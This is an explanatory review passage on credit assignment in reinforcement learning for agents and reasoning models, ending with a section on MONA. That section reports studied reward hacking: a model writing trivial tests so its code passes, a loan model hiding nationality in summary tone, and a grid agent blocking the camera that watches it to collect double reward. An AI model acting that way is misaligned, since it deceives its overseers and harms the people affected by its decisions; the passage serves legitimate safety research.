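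The theorem covers a one-layer transformer with linear attention. Training changes only the attention weights and follows the exact average gradient, so there is no sampling noise. The model must also start out somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, which assumes a little competence from pretraining. In experiments that relaxed many of these assumptions, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations. It solved 52.9 percent of the hardest problems after training on those alone, and 96.2 percent after training on a mixture of easy and hard ones. It still solved 91.6 percent of them when the mixture left out the hardest problems.

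What the model in the proof learns isn't search, because each point has only one successor and there are no alternatives to compare.

### A proof about backtracking

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (June 2026), Wei and Kim study a task with dead ends. A path leads to a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has K places where L parallel links join two points. The model is not given the target's location and chooses each link based only on the last link it took and its direction of travel. After pretraining, it chooses at random among the available links.

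This makes dead ends hard to leave. At some points on the way back, L of the L + 1 links lead towards the dead end again. If the model imitates only the shortest routes to the target, it learns to go forward but gets no examples of returning, and its expected search time is of order W·L^K. With reinforcement learning, it learns to keep going in the direction it is already heading, and the time falls to order W·K. In a simulation with W = K = 15 and L = 5, where L^K is about 30 billion, the model trained with reinforcement learning needed about 900 steps on average.

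Wei and Kim attribute this to an outcome reward with a length penalty, but the model learns only from the penalty. Every attempt continues until it reaches the target, so the outcome reward is always 1 and only the length varies. The length penalty amounts to a penalty for each step, like the one in Sokoban. The proof also uses exact average gradients, which avoid the noise of uniform credit. It therefore shows that penalizing length can teach efficient backtracking, but gives little evidence on whether a sparse reward can.

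Imitation can also teach backtracking if the examples contain it. Wei and Kim prove that a model trained on routes produced by the model trained with reinforcement learning becomes as efficient as that model, which is consistent with the experiments on Llama. The backtracking is very simple, since the model follows a fixed rule and keeps no record of which branches it has tried.

### Changing an answer without writing

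A model can also reconsider an answer without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (February 2026), Cui and Ye studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that passes its internal activity through the same four layers repeatedly. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so it can produce an answer after any of them. Cui and Ye recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 passes on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions, in 25 different orders.

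Cui and Ye counted a backtrack when the model preferred one option for at least three passes in a row, later preferred another for at least three, and finished with that one. This happened in 32 percent of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34 percent higher than in the rest. In 72 percent of backtracks, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance level of 25 percent, but a third would be a fairer baseline because their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100 percent. The 72 percent is far above both. The model's preferences also took longer to settle when the wrong options were plausible.

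So a model can search without writing the search out, if this counts as search. The evidence is weaker than for the Sokoban planners, because the model chose among four given options and Cui and Ye didn't edit its internal activity to see whether the answer changed. A process that gradually weighs evidence for each option, without searching, could also change its preference midway. Cui and Ye mention no training on outcome rewards for this model, so the process apparently didn't need such training.

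### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests current systems on delayed rewards in unfamiliar situations. Its interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Because its weights don't change during play, the model has to use its memory of the game to work out which actions mattered, like the frozen networks of Wang and colleagues.

People can solve all the games, but leading models scored below 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. That result does not show how later models perform.

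A model's score would not show whether it searches. A model that searches can still fail if it has misunderstood the rules. A model that doesn't search could solve many games by remembering what worked, just as a network could look like a planner in the two-step task by keeping a count.

### Sparse reward, room to think or pretraining

None of these experiments isolated the effect of sparse reward, so they can't rule out that it encourages search. Sparse reward alone is clearly not enough to produce search, since identical rewards had very different effects on Qwen and Llama. The evidence is strongest for pretraining, because Gandhi and colleagues changed it directly and Llama then learned to search in text. The proof about chains shows that some problems require room to write, but placeholder text did not help Llama. Most likely, models learn the habits of search from human text, and the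 outcome reward strengthens the habits that help when there is room to use them.

Uniform credit may still favour search in one respect, because it doesn't penalise a false start when the final answer is correct. In the group of four answers, the failed first attempt did not lower the reward. A method that credits single steps might discourage such attempts, or it might credit the decision to start again and so teach backtracking faster.

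## Finer credit for reasoning models and language agents, from 2024

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, but newer methods credit parts of the answer separately. Most estimate how likely the model is to reach a correct result from each point in its text, and credit each segment with the change in that probability.

Suppose a model solves a problem 20 percent of the time and writes an answer in five segments.

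| Segment | Chance of a correct result afterwards | Credit for the segment | GRPO's credit if the result is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | +2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +2 |

The credits in the third column follow RUDDER's rule for an optimal redistribution. They add up to 0.7, the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The final answer then gets +0.1 if it is right or −0.9 if it is wrong. If the model makes a mistake at the end, GRPO gives all five segments −0.5.

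In practice a program has to estimate these probabilities, and the methods differ mainly in how they do so.

### Rollouts from intermediate points

The most direct way to estimate the value of a partial answer is to have the model finish it several times and count how many results are correct. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses such rollouts in place of a learned value function. Few environments let a program return to an intermediate state, but with text the program only has to give the model the first part of the answer again.

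Large credits are easy to detect this way, but small ones take many rollouts. The rise from 0.2 to 0.6 reaches two standard errors with 10 rollouts at each point, while the drop from 0.6 to 0.5 needs 196. With only 10, the program would credit the mistake in segment 4 as an improvement about a quarter of the time.

Long answers add to the compute that rollouts need. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used about 80 GPU-hours to run 20 rollouts from each of up to 40 points in answers to 500 mathematics problems. Cutting the rollouts short saves time, but they found that it stops many before they reach a correct answer, so the estimated chances of success are too low.

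Rollouts are a form of lookahead, since the program simulates several futures from one point. The simulation is exact because the next state is the old text plus whatever the model writes. Kazemnejad and colleagues distinguish their method from Monte Carlo tree search because it uses rollouts only to estimate values during training, and the trained model writes its answers without them. The method is still background planning, like Dyna's, in that it uses simulated consequences to improve the policy.

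### The model's own answer probabilities

RREDCoT avoids generating new text. It shares an author, Sepp Hochreiter, with RUDDER, but uses the language model itself in place of RUDDER's LSTM.

The program first splits a finished answer at line breaks and similar markers. It then merges neighbouring segments, starting with those where the model was least uncertain, until it has the number of segments it wants. At the end of each segment t, it computes two probabilities under the model. R_t is the probability of the known correct answer if the model answered immediately, and v_t is the probability that it would continue with a reference solution from the dataset. The credit for segment t is proportional to

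(R_t − R_{t−1}) + (v_t − v_{t−1}).

Scoring a given text takes far less computation than generating one. For the same 500 answers, computing these credits took about 0.3 GPU-hours.

The second term stands in for the chance of success if the model keeps thinking. With N reference solutions, Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that chance as

v̂(s) = (1/N)·Σ p(y | u, s)·p(u | s)·ζ(y),

where the sum runs over the reference solutions u and their answers y, and ζ(y) is 1 for a correct answer. With a single reference, the estimate leaves out the probability of every other correct solution, so it can only be too low.

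This matters most when a problem has several good solutions. Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem by algebra and a 30 percent chance of solving it by geometry, and the reference uses algebra. The true value is 0.6, but the estimate is 0.3. If the next segment commits the model to geometry and raises its chance of success to 0.9, the estimate falls to about zero. This term then gives the segment −0.3 when it should get +0.3. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can become nonsensical in such cases, but expect these cases to be rare in mathematics. The first term may correct part of the error once the right answer becomes likely.

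They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps with each method and tested it with eight attempts per question.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Minerva | 90.6% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.1% | 80.4% | 82.3% |

Each AIME has 30 questions, so the largest gain over GRPO is 14 more correct answers out of 240. RREDCoT also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, enough to train for longer with GRPO. Ielanskyi and colleagues don't report answer length or backtracking, so their results don't show whether the model searched differently.

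The language model has been described as its own world model. The rules of the text environment are trivial, so the model has only its own later writing to predict. RUDDER kept its predictor separate from the policy, but here both are the same network. The model still can't compute these credits when it answers a new question, because that requires the reference answer. To judge its progress without the reference answer, it would have to learn to estimate the credits.

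### Process reward models

A process reward model is a separate network trained to score each step of an answer. Some learn from people's judgements of individual steps, which are expensive to collect. Others learn to predict the results of many simulated rollouts, much as a chess network can learn to predict the results of many searches.

The two kinds of training data can give the same step different scores. A human judge may approve a correct line of algebra even though it doesn't raise the chance of success. Segments 1 and 2 in the five-segment example could both be steps like this.

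A process reward model's scores don't require the correct answer, as RREDCoT's credits do, so a program can also use them at decision time. The program can have the language model propose several next steps and keep the one with the highest score. The evaluator built for credit assignment is then part of a search outside the language model.

A separate evaluator can become less accurate as the policy changes, because the policy starts to write text unlike the evaluator's training data. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared their credits with the scores of one process reward model on 100 answers, and found that the credits agreed better with whether the final answer was correct.

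### Traces without a value function

*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) adapts eligibility traces to language models. GRPO has no value function to supply the TD errors, so the method combines traces with GRPO's single score for the answer. The paper reports an average gain of 3 points over GRPO on five benchmarks.

Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, write out the update that results when the answer's advantage A replaces every TD error. Leaving clipping aside, token j of an answer with T tokens gets the weight

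A·[1 + γλ + (γλ)² + … + (γλ)^{T−j}] = A·[1 − (γλ)^{T−j+1}]/(1 − γλ).

With γλ = 0.9, the last token gets A and tokens far from the end get almost 10A. In an answer of 5,000 tokens, only the last 43 differ from 10A by more than 1 percent, so credit is again nearly uniform, but with larger updates. Every step passes back the same number, so the trace provides no basis for distinguishing one step from another.

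Mou and colleagues' own method, S-trace, applies the trace only to the 20 percent of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Those tokens get about 10A and the others get A. The idea is that uncertain tokens mark places where the answer could have gone another way. On Qwen3-4B, S-trace solved 64.7 percent of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, about 6 points more than GRPO. With randomly chosen tokens it still reached 61.1 percent, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the gain. The selection also ignores whether the choice made at a particular token helped, so its credit is cruder than the changes in probability in the table.

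### Credit for the actions of language agents

Language agents act in an environment over many turns, for example by clicking through a web shop, and often learn only at the end whether they succeeded. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the ratio h/π to this setting. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action. It adds the resulting credit to GRPO's.

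The theory requires dividing an action's hindsight probability by its original probability π, but HCAPO divides it by the average hindsight probability of all actions in the episode. This can change how actions rank. Suppose knowing the outcome leaves a routine action's probability at 0.95 but raises a decisive action's from 0.3 to 0.9. The correct ratios are 1 and 3. If the episode has only these two actions, the average is 0.925 and HCAPO's ratios are 1.03 and 0.97, so the routine action gets slightly more credit.

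The method nevertheless outperformed GRPO in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its success rate was 91.4 percent in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6 percent for GRPO, and 73.8 percent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 66.1 percent. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state, reached 90.8 and 72.8 percent. Computing the hindsight scores took only 8.3 percent of training time.

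*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) bases credit on the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, "You open" counts as progress and "Nothing happens" as failure, and several failures in a row reduce the credit further. An agent exploring for a cup gets extra credit for opening an empty drawer, because the drawer opened. HCAPO, which uses hindsight, may instead assign that action a low probability, given that the cup turned up in another drawer.

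*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Guide, a method in which the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. The assessment helps the agent choose the action. During part of training, each assessment also adds +0.1, 0 or −0.1 to the reward for the whole episode. GRPO is then applied to this total, so every token in the episode still gets the same credit.

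With Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld success was 86.7 percent for GRPO, 91.4 percent when the agent also wrote assessments, and 96.9 percent when the assessments also earned rewards. The agent does part of the evaluation in text at decision time, and training makes it better at this. Rewarding assessments also gives the agent an incentive to assess itself favourably. If success earns 1, thirty favourable assessments would earn 3. The program therefore phases out the assessment reward before training ends.

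### Progress and false starts

Whether finer credit reduces search depends on how it treats attempts that fail. Exact credit needn't discourage attempts that might fail. Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of reaching a correct result, and it tries an approach that has a 30 percent chance of working. If the approach works, the chance of a correct result rises to 0.9; if not, it falls to 0.15. The attempt therefore earns +0.7 or −0.05, which averages to +0.175. Abandoning a dead end also gets positive credit if it improves the model's chances. But an estimator that recognizes only one reference solution could still penalize a useful detour.

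*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu et al., 2025) applies this idea to thinking time. It treats an answer as a series of attempts in which the model can build on earlier attempts, and rewards the progress each one makes towards a correct result. It measures wasted effort by cumulative regret, which sums the gap after each attempt between the model's chance of success and that of the best possible model with the same budget.

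If the best possible chance in the five-segment example were 0.9 throughout, the regret would be 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.1. Leaving out the two idle segments would reduce it to 0.7. Credit for progress alone gives idle segments zero, so it neither encourages nor discourages them, whereas GRPO gives them +2 whenever the answer is correct. Finer credit can therefore shorten answers even without a length penalty, because training stops reinforcing text that did nothing.

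An experiment in *ATTNPO* (2026) supports this. The method uses the model's attention to identify redundant steps. Reducing the positive credit for those steps was enough to make the reasoning much shorter than with an earlier method for efficient reasoning. Also reducing the penalties on necessary steps barely changed the length but improved accuracy.

### Wasted search and useful search

Answers can also get shorter because the model stops doing useful reasoning. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps the reasoning up to a point where it already supports the correct answer and penalizes unnecessary thinking after it. The method normally shields the earlier reasoning from the penalty. Without this protection, thinking before that point shrank the most, and accuracy later fell. Anyone who looked only at length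 early in training could have mistaken this for greater efficiency.

Fewer steps with better results are more encouraging, though they don't show what the model left out. In WebShop, HCAPO's agents took about 5.8 steps per episode, compared with 7.8 for GRPO's. Tan and colleagues also report fewer "redundant" actions, but they define these by the same hindsight score they use in training. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long-horizon agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that training and evaluation may share assumptions about what counts as progress. The number of steps is better evidence here because it doesn't depend on the hindsight score.

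S-trace and Mou and colleagues' version of GRPO-λ also produced shorter answers than GRPO, though the latter was no more accurate than GRPO overall. Mou and colleagues suggest that answers are shorter because traces emphasize early tokens and so suppress noise near the end. But by the formula above, the emphasis differs only over the last few dozen tokens, so the larger updates may explain more of the shortening. Mou and colleagues didn't measure backtracking.

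In the most informative experiment, from *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) count several kinds of behaviour separately. They look for places where a model states an answer and then keeps thinking. Their method, DASH, gives positive credit to a segment that ends in a correct answer and negative credit to one that ends in a wrong answer. Each time the model confirms the same correct answer, it earns less credit. If the model finds the right answer and then abandons it, training can reinforce the reasoning that found the answer and discourage the reasoning that followed.

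DASH was added to DR-GRPO, a variant of GRPO with less bias towards long answers. The table gives averages for a 4-billion-parameter model over four sets of mathematics problems. The behaviours were counted by searching for typical phrases.

| | DR-GRPO | DR-GRPO with DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| Abandoned approaches per answer | 1.80 | 1.07 |
| Contradictions noticed per answer | 0.85 | 0.96 |
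| Expressions of doubt per 100 tokens | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Change in answer length | | +0.03% |

Finer credit changed how the model searched, as it switched approach 41 percent less often while writing just as much. DASH didn't use the phrase counts that measured this switching in training, so the result is less circular than HCAPO's count of redundant actions.

It is harder to tell whether the remaining search was more useful. Lee and colleagues interpret the extra contradictions as productive error-checking. But on AIME 2025, contradictions rose while accuracy fell from 50.3 to 47.5 percent, and accuracy rose most on Minerva, where contradictions fell. Credit for segments also wasn't enough by itself. DASH combined with ordinary GRPO averaged 57.5 percent accuracy, compared with 57.0 percent for ordinary GRPO alone, but the combination fell to 54.6 percent without a partial reward for answers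 that had been right at some point.

Lee and colleagues also tried GRPO with a bonus for short correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 61.8 to 58.5 percent, which they attribute to weaker self-correction. A general reward for brevity can thus remove useful search as well as unnecessary text.

How much backtracking is useful depends on the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that backtracking hurt models on factual questions but helped with arithmetic under unfamiliar rules. Whether the models backtracked depended more on superficial wording than on the problem. Starting an answer with "Okay", for instance, tended to trigger backtracking. A training method that reduced backtracking on all tasks could improve results on factual questions but worsen them on tasks that require search.

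All these measurements are of text or actions, and a model can write less while computing more internally. Some of Qwen's checking in Countdown probably became internal in this way. Finer credit could encourage this shift, because a written check that changes nothing earns no credit once the network can do the check internally. Answer length alone can't be used to tell whether a model is checking internally or has stopped checking.

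## How to test whether better credit assignment reduces internal planning

Researchers have either improved credit assignment without looking for planning inside the agent, or looked for planning without varying credit assignment. An experiment that does both would train the same network on the same task with several credit assignment methods, then measure planning in each trained agent. No published version has turned up. Bush and colleagues leave open which features of training made their Sokoban agent plan.

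### The nearest published comparisons

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares TD learning with Monte Carlo learning on a grid where agents carry boxes to targets. In one test, agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the TD agent did this almost perfectly and the Monte Carlo agents did much worse. With four boxes, the TD agent also failed every time. In another test, agents practised moving two of three boxes, then had to move all three, and most Monte Carlo agents did nearly as well as TD agents. The size of the value network made more difference than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning.

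Bortkiewicz and colleagues measured success on new tasks but didn't look for plans inside the networks. Their agents could also pick boxes up again, so they could undo any mistake and had less reason to look ahead than agents in Sokoban do.

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the amount of computation instead of the method of credit assignment. Their network can run the same layer up to ten times before each action. One of their tasks is Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. On a four-by-five board, the network solved 72 percent of its training puzzles with ten passes, while a conventional deep network with about five times as many parameters solved less than 1 percent. An experiment on credit assignment therefore has to give all agents the same number of parameters and the same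 amount of computation.

### A Sokoban experiment

The DRC is a good network to start with, since researchers already know how to find plans in it. One group of agents could learn with one-step TD (λ = 0) and another with λ-returns (λ = 0.97). A third group could use RUDDER's return decomposition, and a fourth could use temporal value transport.

Ordinary Sokoban doesn't suit temporal value transport, because the agent sees the whole board and can predict its return without recalling anything. Experimenters could add two spare targets to each level and give all six targets different point values, visible only during the first five steps. The agent would then have to remember these values to predict its return. All agents should have the same external memory, whether or not their credit method uses it.

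Experimenters can vary the reward delay without changing the puzzle. In one condition, the agent receives the reward for a target as soon as it pushes a box there. In the other, it receives the total reward 100 steps after the level ends. The longer wait makes learning harder, but nothing the agent does during it affects the reward. Experimenters could also vary the diversity of levels by training on either 10,000 or 900,000 of them.

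Experimenters should also check that the supposedly better methods assign credit more accurately. A Sokoban program can return to any earlier position and play the level out many times from just before and just after a move. With 400 attempts from each position, the estimated change in the chance of success has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Experimenters can then compare the credit each method gave the move with this measured change.

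### Choosing the discount factor

The effect of discounting is harder to keep equal across conditions. With γ = 0.97, a reward loses 95 percent of its value over 100 steps of waiting, so agents in the delayed condition might plan less only because the discounted reward is too small to make planning worthwhile. Setting γ = 1 would avoid this, but temporal value transport only sends value back over gaps longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps. That threshold becomes infinite at γ = 1, so no value would be sent back.

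The best discount factor also depends on how far apart the rewards are. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect 40 rewards placed in two clusters. When the clusters were tight, agents did best with γ = 0.938, which gives a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), of about 16 steps. When the rewards were more spread out, the best value was 0.969, or about 32 steps. Less discounting also worked better when there were fewer rewards. These agents used tables of stored values, so a longer horizon did not mean more internal search.

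Another of their examples shows that changing γ can change which action is best. Going left earns 10 immediately, while going right earns 0, then 50, then −50. Right is better when

50γ − 50γ² > 10,

which holds for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72. Changing λ doesn't have this effect. Experimenters could therefore run all methods with the same γ below 1, then repeat the comparison with the best γ for each method and delay. They should score every agent by its undiscounted return.

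### Measuring planning

The simplest measure is how many more new levels an agent solves when it gets six thinking steps before its first move. Raw percentages can mislead because an agent that already solves 95 percent of levels has little room to improve. Going from 95 to 96 percent raises the odds of success by about a quarter, slightly more than going from 50 to 55 percent does. Experimenters should compare odds as well as percentages, and use levels of several difficulties.

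Ghugare and colleagues' "value of compute" could show when the extra computation matters. Adapted to the DRC, it compares an agent that always makes three passes per move with one that makes a single pass for the next n moves and then returns to three. The loss is

v_3(s_0) − [ r_0 + γ·r_1 + … + γ^{n−1}·r_{n−1} + γ^n·v_3(s_n) ],

where v_3 is the value of always using three passes, and the rewards and the state s_n come from the moves with a single pass. In Ghugare and colleagues' box-moving task, which compared five passes with one, the loss was greatest in the first half of the episode. A planner should likewise lose most before moves it can't undo.

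Experimenters would also train a probe on each agent to predict future box pushes, and compare it with a probe given only the board and the prices. If the agent's probe predicts much better, that suggests the network has computed something about its future moves. Experimenters would then edit the decoded plan to test whether the agent uses it, which accurate prediction alone would not show. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the direction in which the player would leave each square. It scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses, but edits based on it redirected the player only 7 percent of the time.

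Finally, experimenters could test each trained agent with new combinations of prices and on larger boards. Changing the prices resembles devaluing food in experiments with rats, except that the agent sees the change before it acts. The network needs output layers that work on boards of any size, so that experimenters don't have to replace them after training.

### Equal training and equal performance

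Suppose agents with better credit assignment solve 70 percent of levels after 40 million steps of training, while agents with one-step TD need 120 million. Comparing them at 40 million steps could show planning only in the first group, even if both groups plan equally well once they solve 70 percent. In the FAR AI agent, the benefit of thinking steps on medium levels shrank later in training, so the result could even reverse depending on when the agents are compared.

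Experimenters should therefore save copies of each agent throughout training, and compare the agents after the same number of steps and again when each first solves, say, 50, 70 and 80 percent of levels. The second comparison is imperfect because one agent will have seen more levels than the other. If one-step TD never learns the delayed version, it won't produce an equally good agent to compare, and experimenters will have to shorten the delay.

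Better credit assignment also changes the training data, because an agent that improves sooner reaches different positions. Ghugare and colleagues separated the effects of data and computation by training a passive agent on the experience of an active one. An agent with five passes learned well from data collected by an agent with one pass, even though the one-pass agent performed poorly. The same set-up could train all credit assignment methods on identical episodes. It should supplement normal training rather than replace it, because learning from another agent's actions can be harder.

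If an auxiliary return predictor shares layers with the policy, training it can improve the policy in ways unrelated to credit assignment. To control for this, every agent could train the same predictor, with only the RUDDER group using its output to move rewards. A comparison with a predictor that shares no layers with the policy would show how much the sharing matters.

The number of training runs matters too. If the gain from thinking has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, a difference of 2 points between methods reaches two standard errors when

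2 = 2·√(4/n + 4/n), which gives n = 8.

Testing four methods at two delays and two amounts of variety, with eight runs of each combination, would take 128 runs. At 250 million steps per run, the number Bush and colleagues used, the total would be 32 billion steps, 16 times as many as the FAR AI agent was trained for. A pilot with one-step TD and RUDDER on the large set of levels would need only 32 runs.

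### What the results might look like

The numbers in this table are invented. They compare agents that each solve 80 percent of new levels.

| Measure | One-step TD | Better credit removes the pressure | Better credit moves the search | Better credit makes planning easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from six thinking steps | 5 points | 1 point | 1 point | 8 points |
| Probe's lead over a board-and-price probe | 30 points | 5 points | 5 points | 40 points |
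| Edits that redirect a box | 50% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Share of the best possible price total, with new prices | 70% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Success lost when the memory is cut off | 10 points | 10 points | 30 points | 10 points |

Every agent performs somewhat worse without access to the memory, because the memory holds the prices. A much larger drop in performance would suggest that the search had moved into the memory, but experimenters would still have to check that the memory wasn't just storing more facts.

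The table can't show whether planning has been removed or has moved into training, where a credit method simulates futures and the policy stores the results. Experimenters have to examine the training program to find out. RUDDER and temporal value transport don't simulate futures, so a loss of planning under those methods would be better evidence that planning has been removed.

If delayed reward leads agents to plan, one-step TD agents should plan more in the delayed condition at equal performance, and better credit assignment should reduce the difference. If level variety leads agents to plan, those trained on 900,000 levels should plan more than those trained on 10,000, whichever credit assignment method they use.

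### A parallel experiment with reasoning models

The arithmetic puzzle Countdown would suit an experiment on language models, because a program can check each line of a solution and count the combinations a model tries. Copies of the same model could train with GRPO's uniform credit, with credit estimated from rollouts after each line, or with RREDCoT's estimates, which take less compute than rollouts. To vary the delay, the program could reward each puzzle separately or give one total reward after ten unrelated puzzles.

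Experiments need to vary the starting model separately from the credit assignment method. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses actions that change only an agent's thoughts. In its theory, these actions don't improve an optimal policy, but they can help early in training by letting the agent use abilities it already has. Whether thinking emerges therefore depends on the initial policy. Experimenters could test every credit assignment method from two versions of Llama, one before and one after it is trained to imitate solutions with backtracking.

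Researchers could take models with equal accuracy and limit how much each one writes. If a model searches in text, a limit of 50 tokens should greatly reduce its accuracy. If finer credit assignment has moved the search inside the network, the model should write fewer attempts but be more accurate than before when it has to answer immediately. Probes could test whether the model's internal activity predicts an operation several lines before the model writes it, and edits to that activity could test whether the model uses that information. Puzzles with a newly defined operation would show whether a model that searches less can still solve unfamiliar problems.

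### MONA and shorter horizons

Another way to discourage long-range planning is to stop rewarding it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents to consider only the reward for their next action, but let an overseer add approval for actions that seemed useful later. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses

π(s) = argmax_a [ r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) ],

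where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions that its developers wouldn't want.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write correct but trivial tests. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

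In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans from the summaries alone. The correct decisions in the data always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced its accuracy but had no effect on the MONA model.

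In the remaining experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees the box go in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and be rewarded for both. Agents trained with longer horizons learned to do this, but agents trained with MONA didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, an ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of episodes and a MONA agent in none.

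Better credit assignment would make this hack easier to learn. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1, and each step loses 0.01. Suppose pushing in one box takes 10 steps, for a return of 0.9, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 20, for a return of 1.8. If the agent does each half the time, its expected return is 1.35. An optimal redistribution gives the agent +0.45 as soon as it blocks the camera, because that move raises its expected return to 1.8. With MONA, an overseer who wants one box in the hole would not approve of blocking the camera, so the agent gets only −0.01 for that move. Both methods let the agent learn from immediate rewards, but MONA can change which policy is best, while redistribution can't.

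The source of the approval is therefore crucial. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model completed the episode, and the hacking returned. Rollouts that assign credit for real outcomes have the same weakness.

Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes can be hard to learn from. Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned estimate. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes, compared to 99.9 percent with exact approval. The run had only 1,536 training steps, so we can't infer much from it about what a fully trained agent would do.

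None of these experiments measured planning inside the agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that agents trained for immediate reward can still behave in ways that work over longer periods, and that MONA only removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks. An agent might search ahead to work out which action the overseer will approve. The Sokoban experiment could test this by adding a group of agents trained with MONA, using a program that solves the levels to provide the approval. If those agents still performed better with thinking steps and followed edits to their plans, the short reward horizon would not have stopped them from searching.
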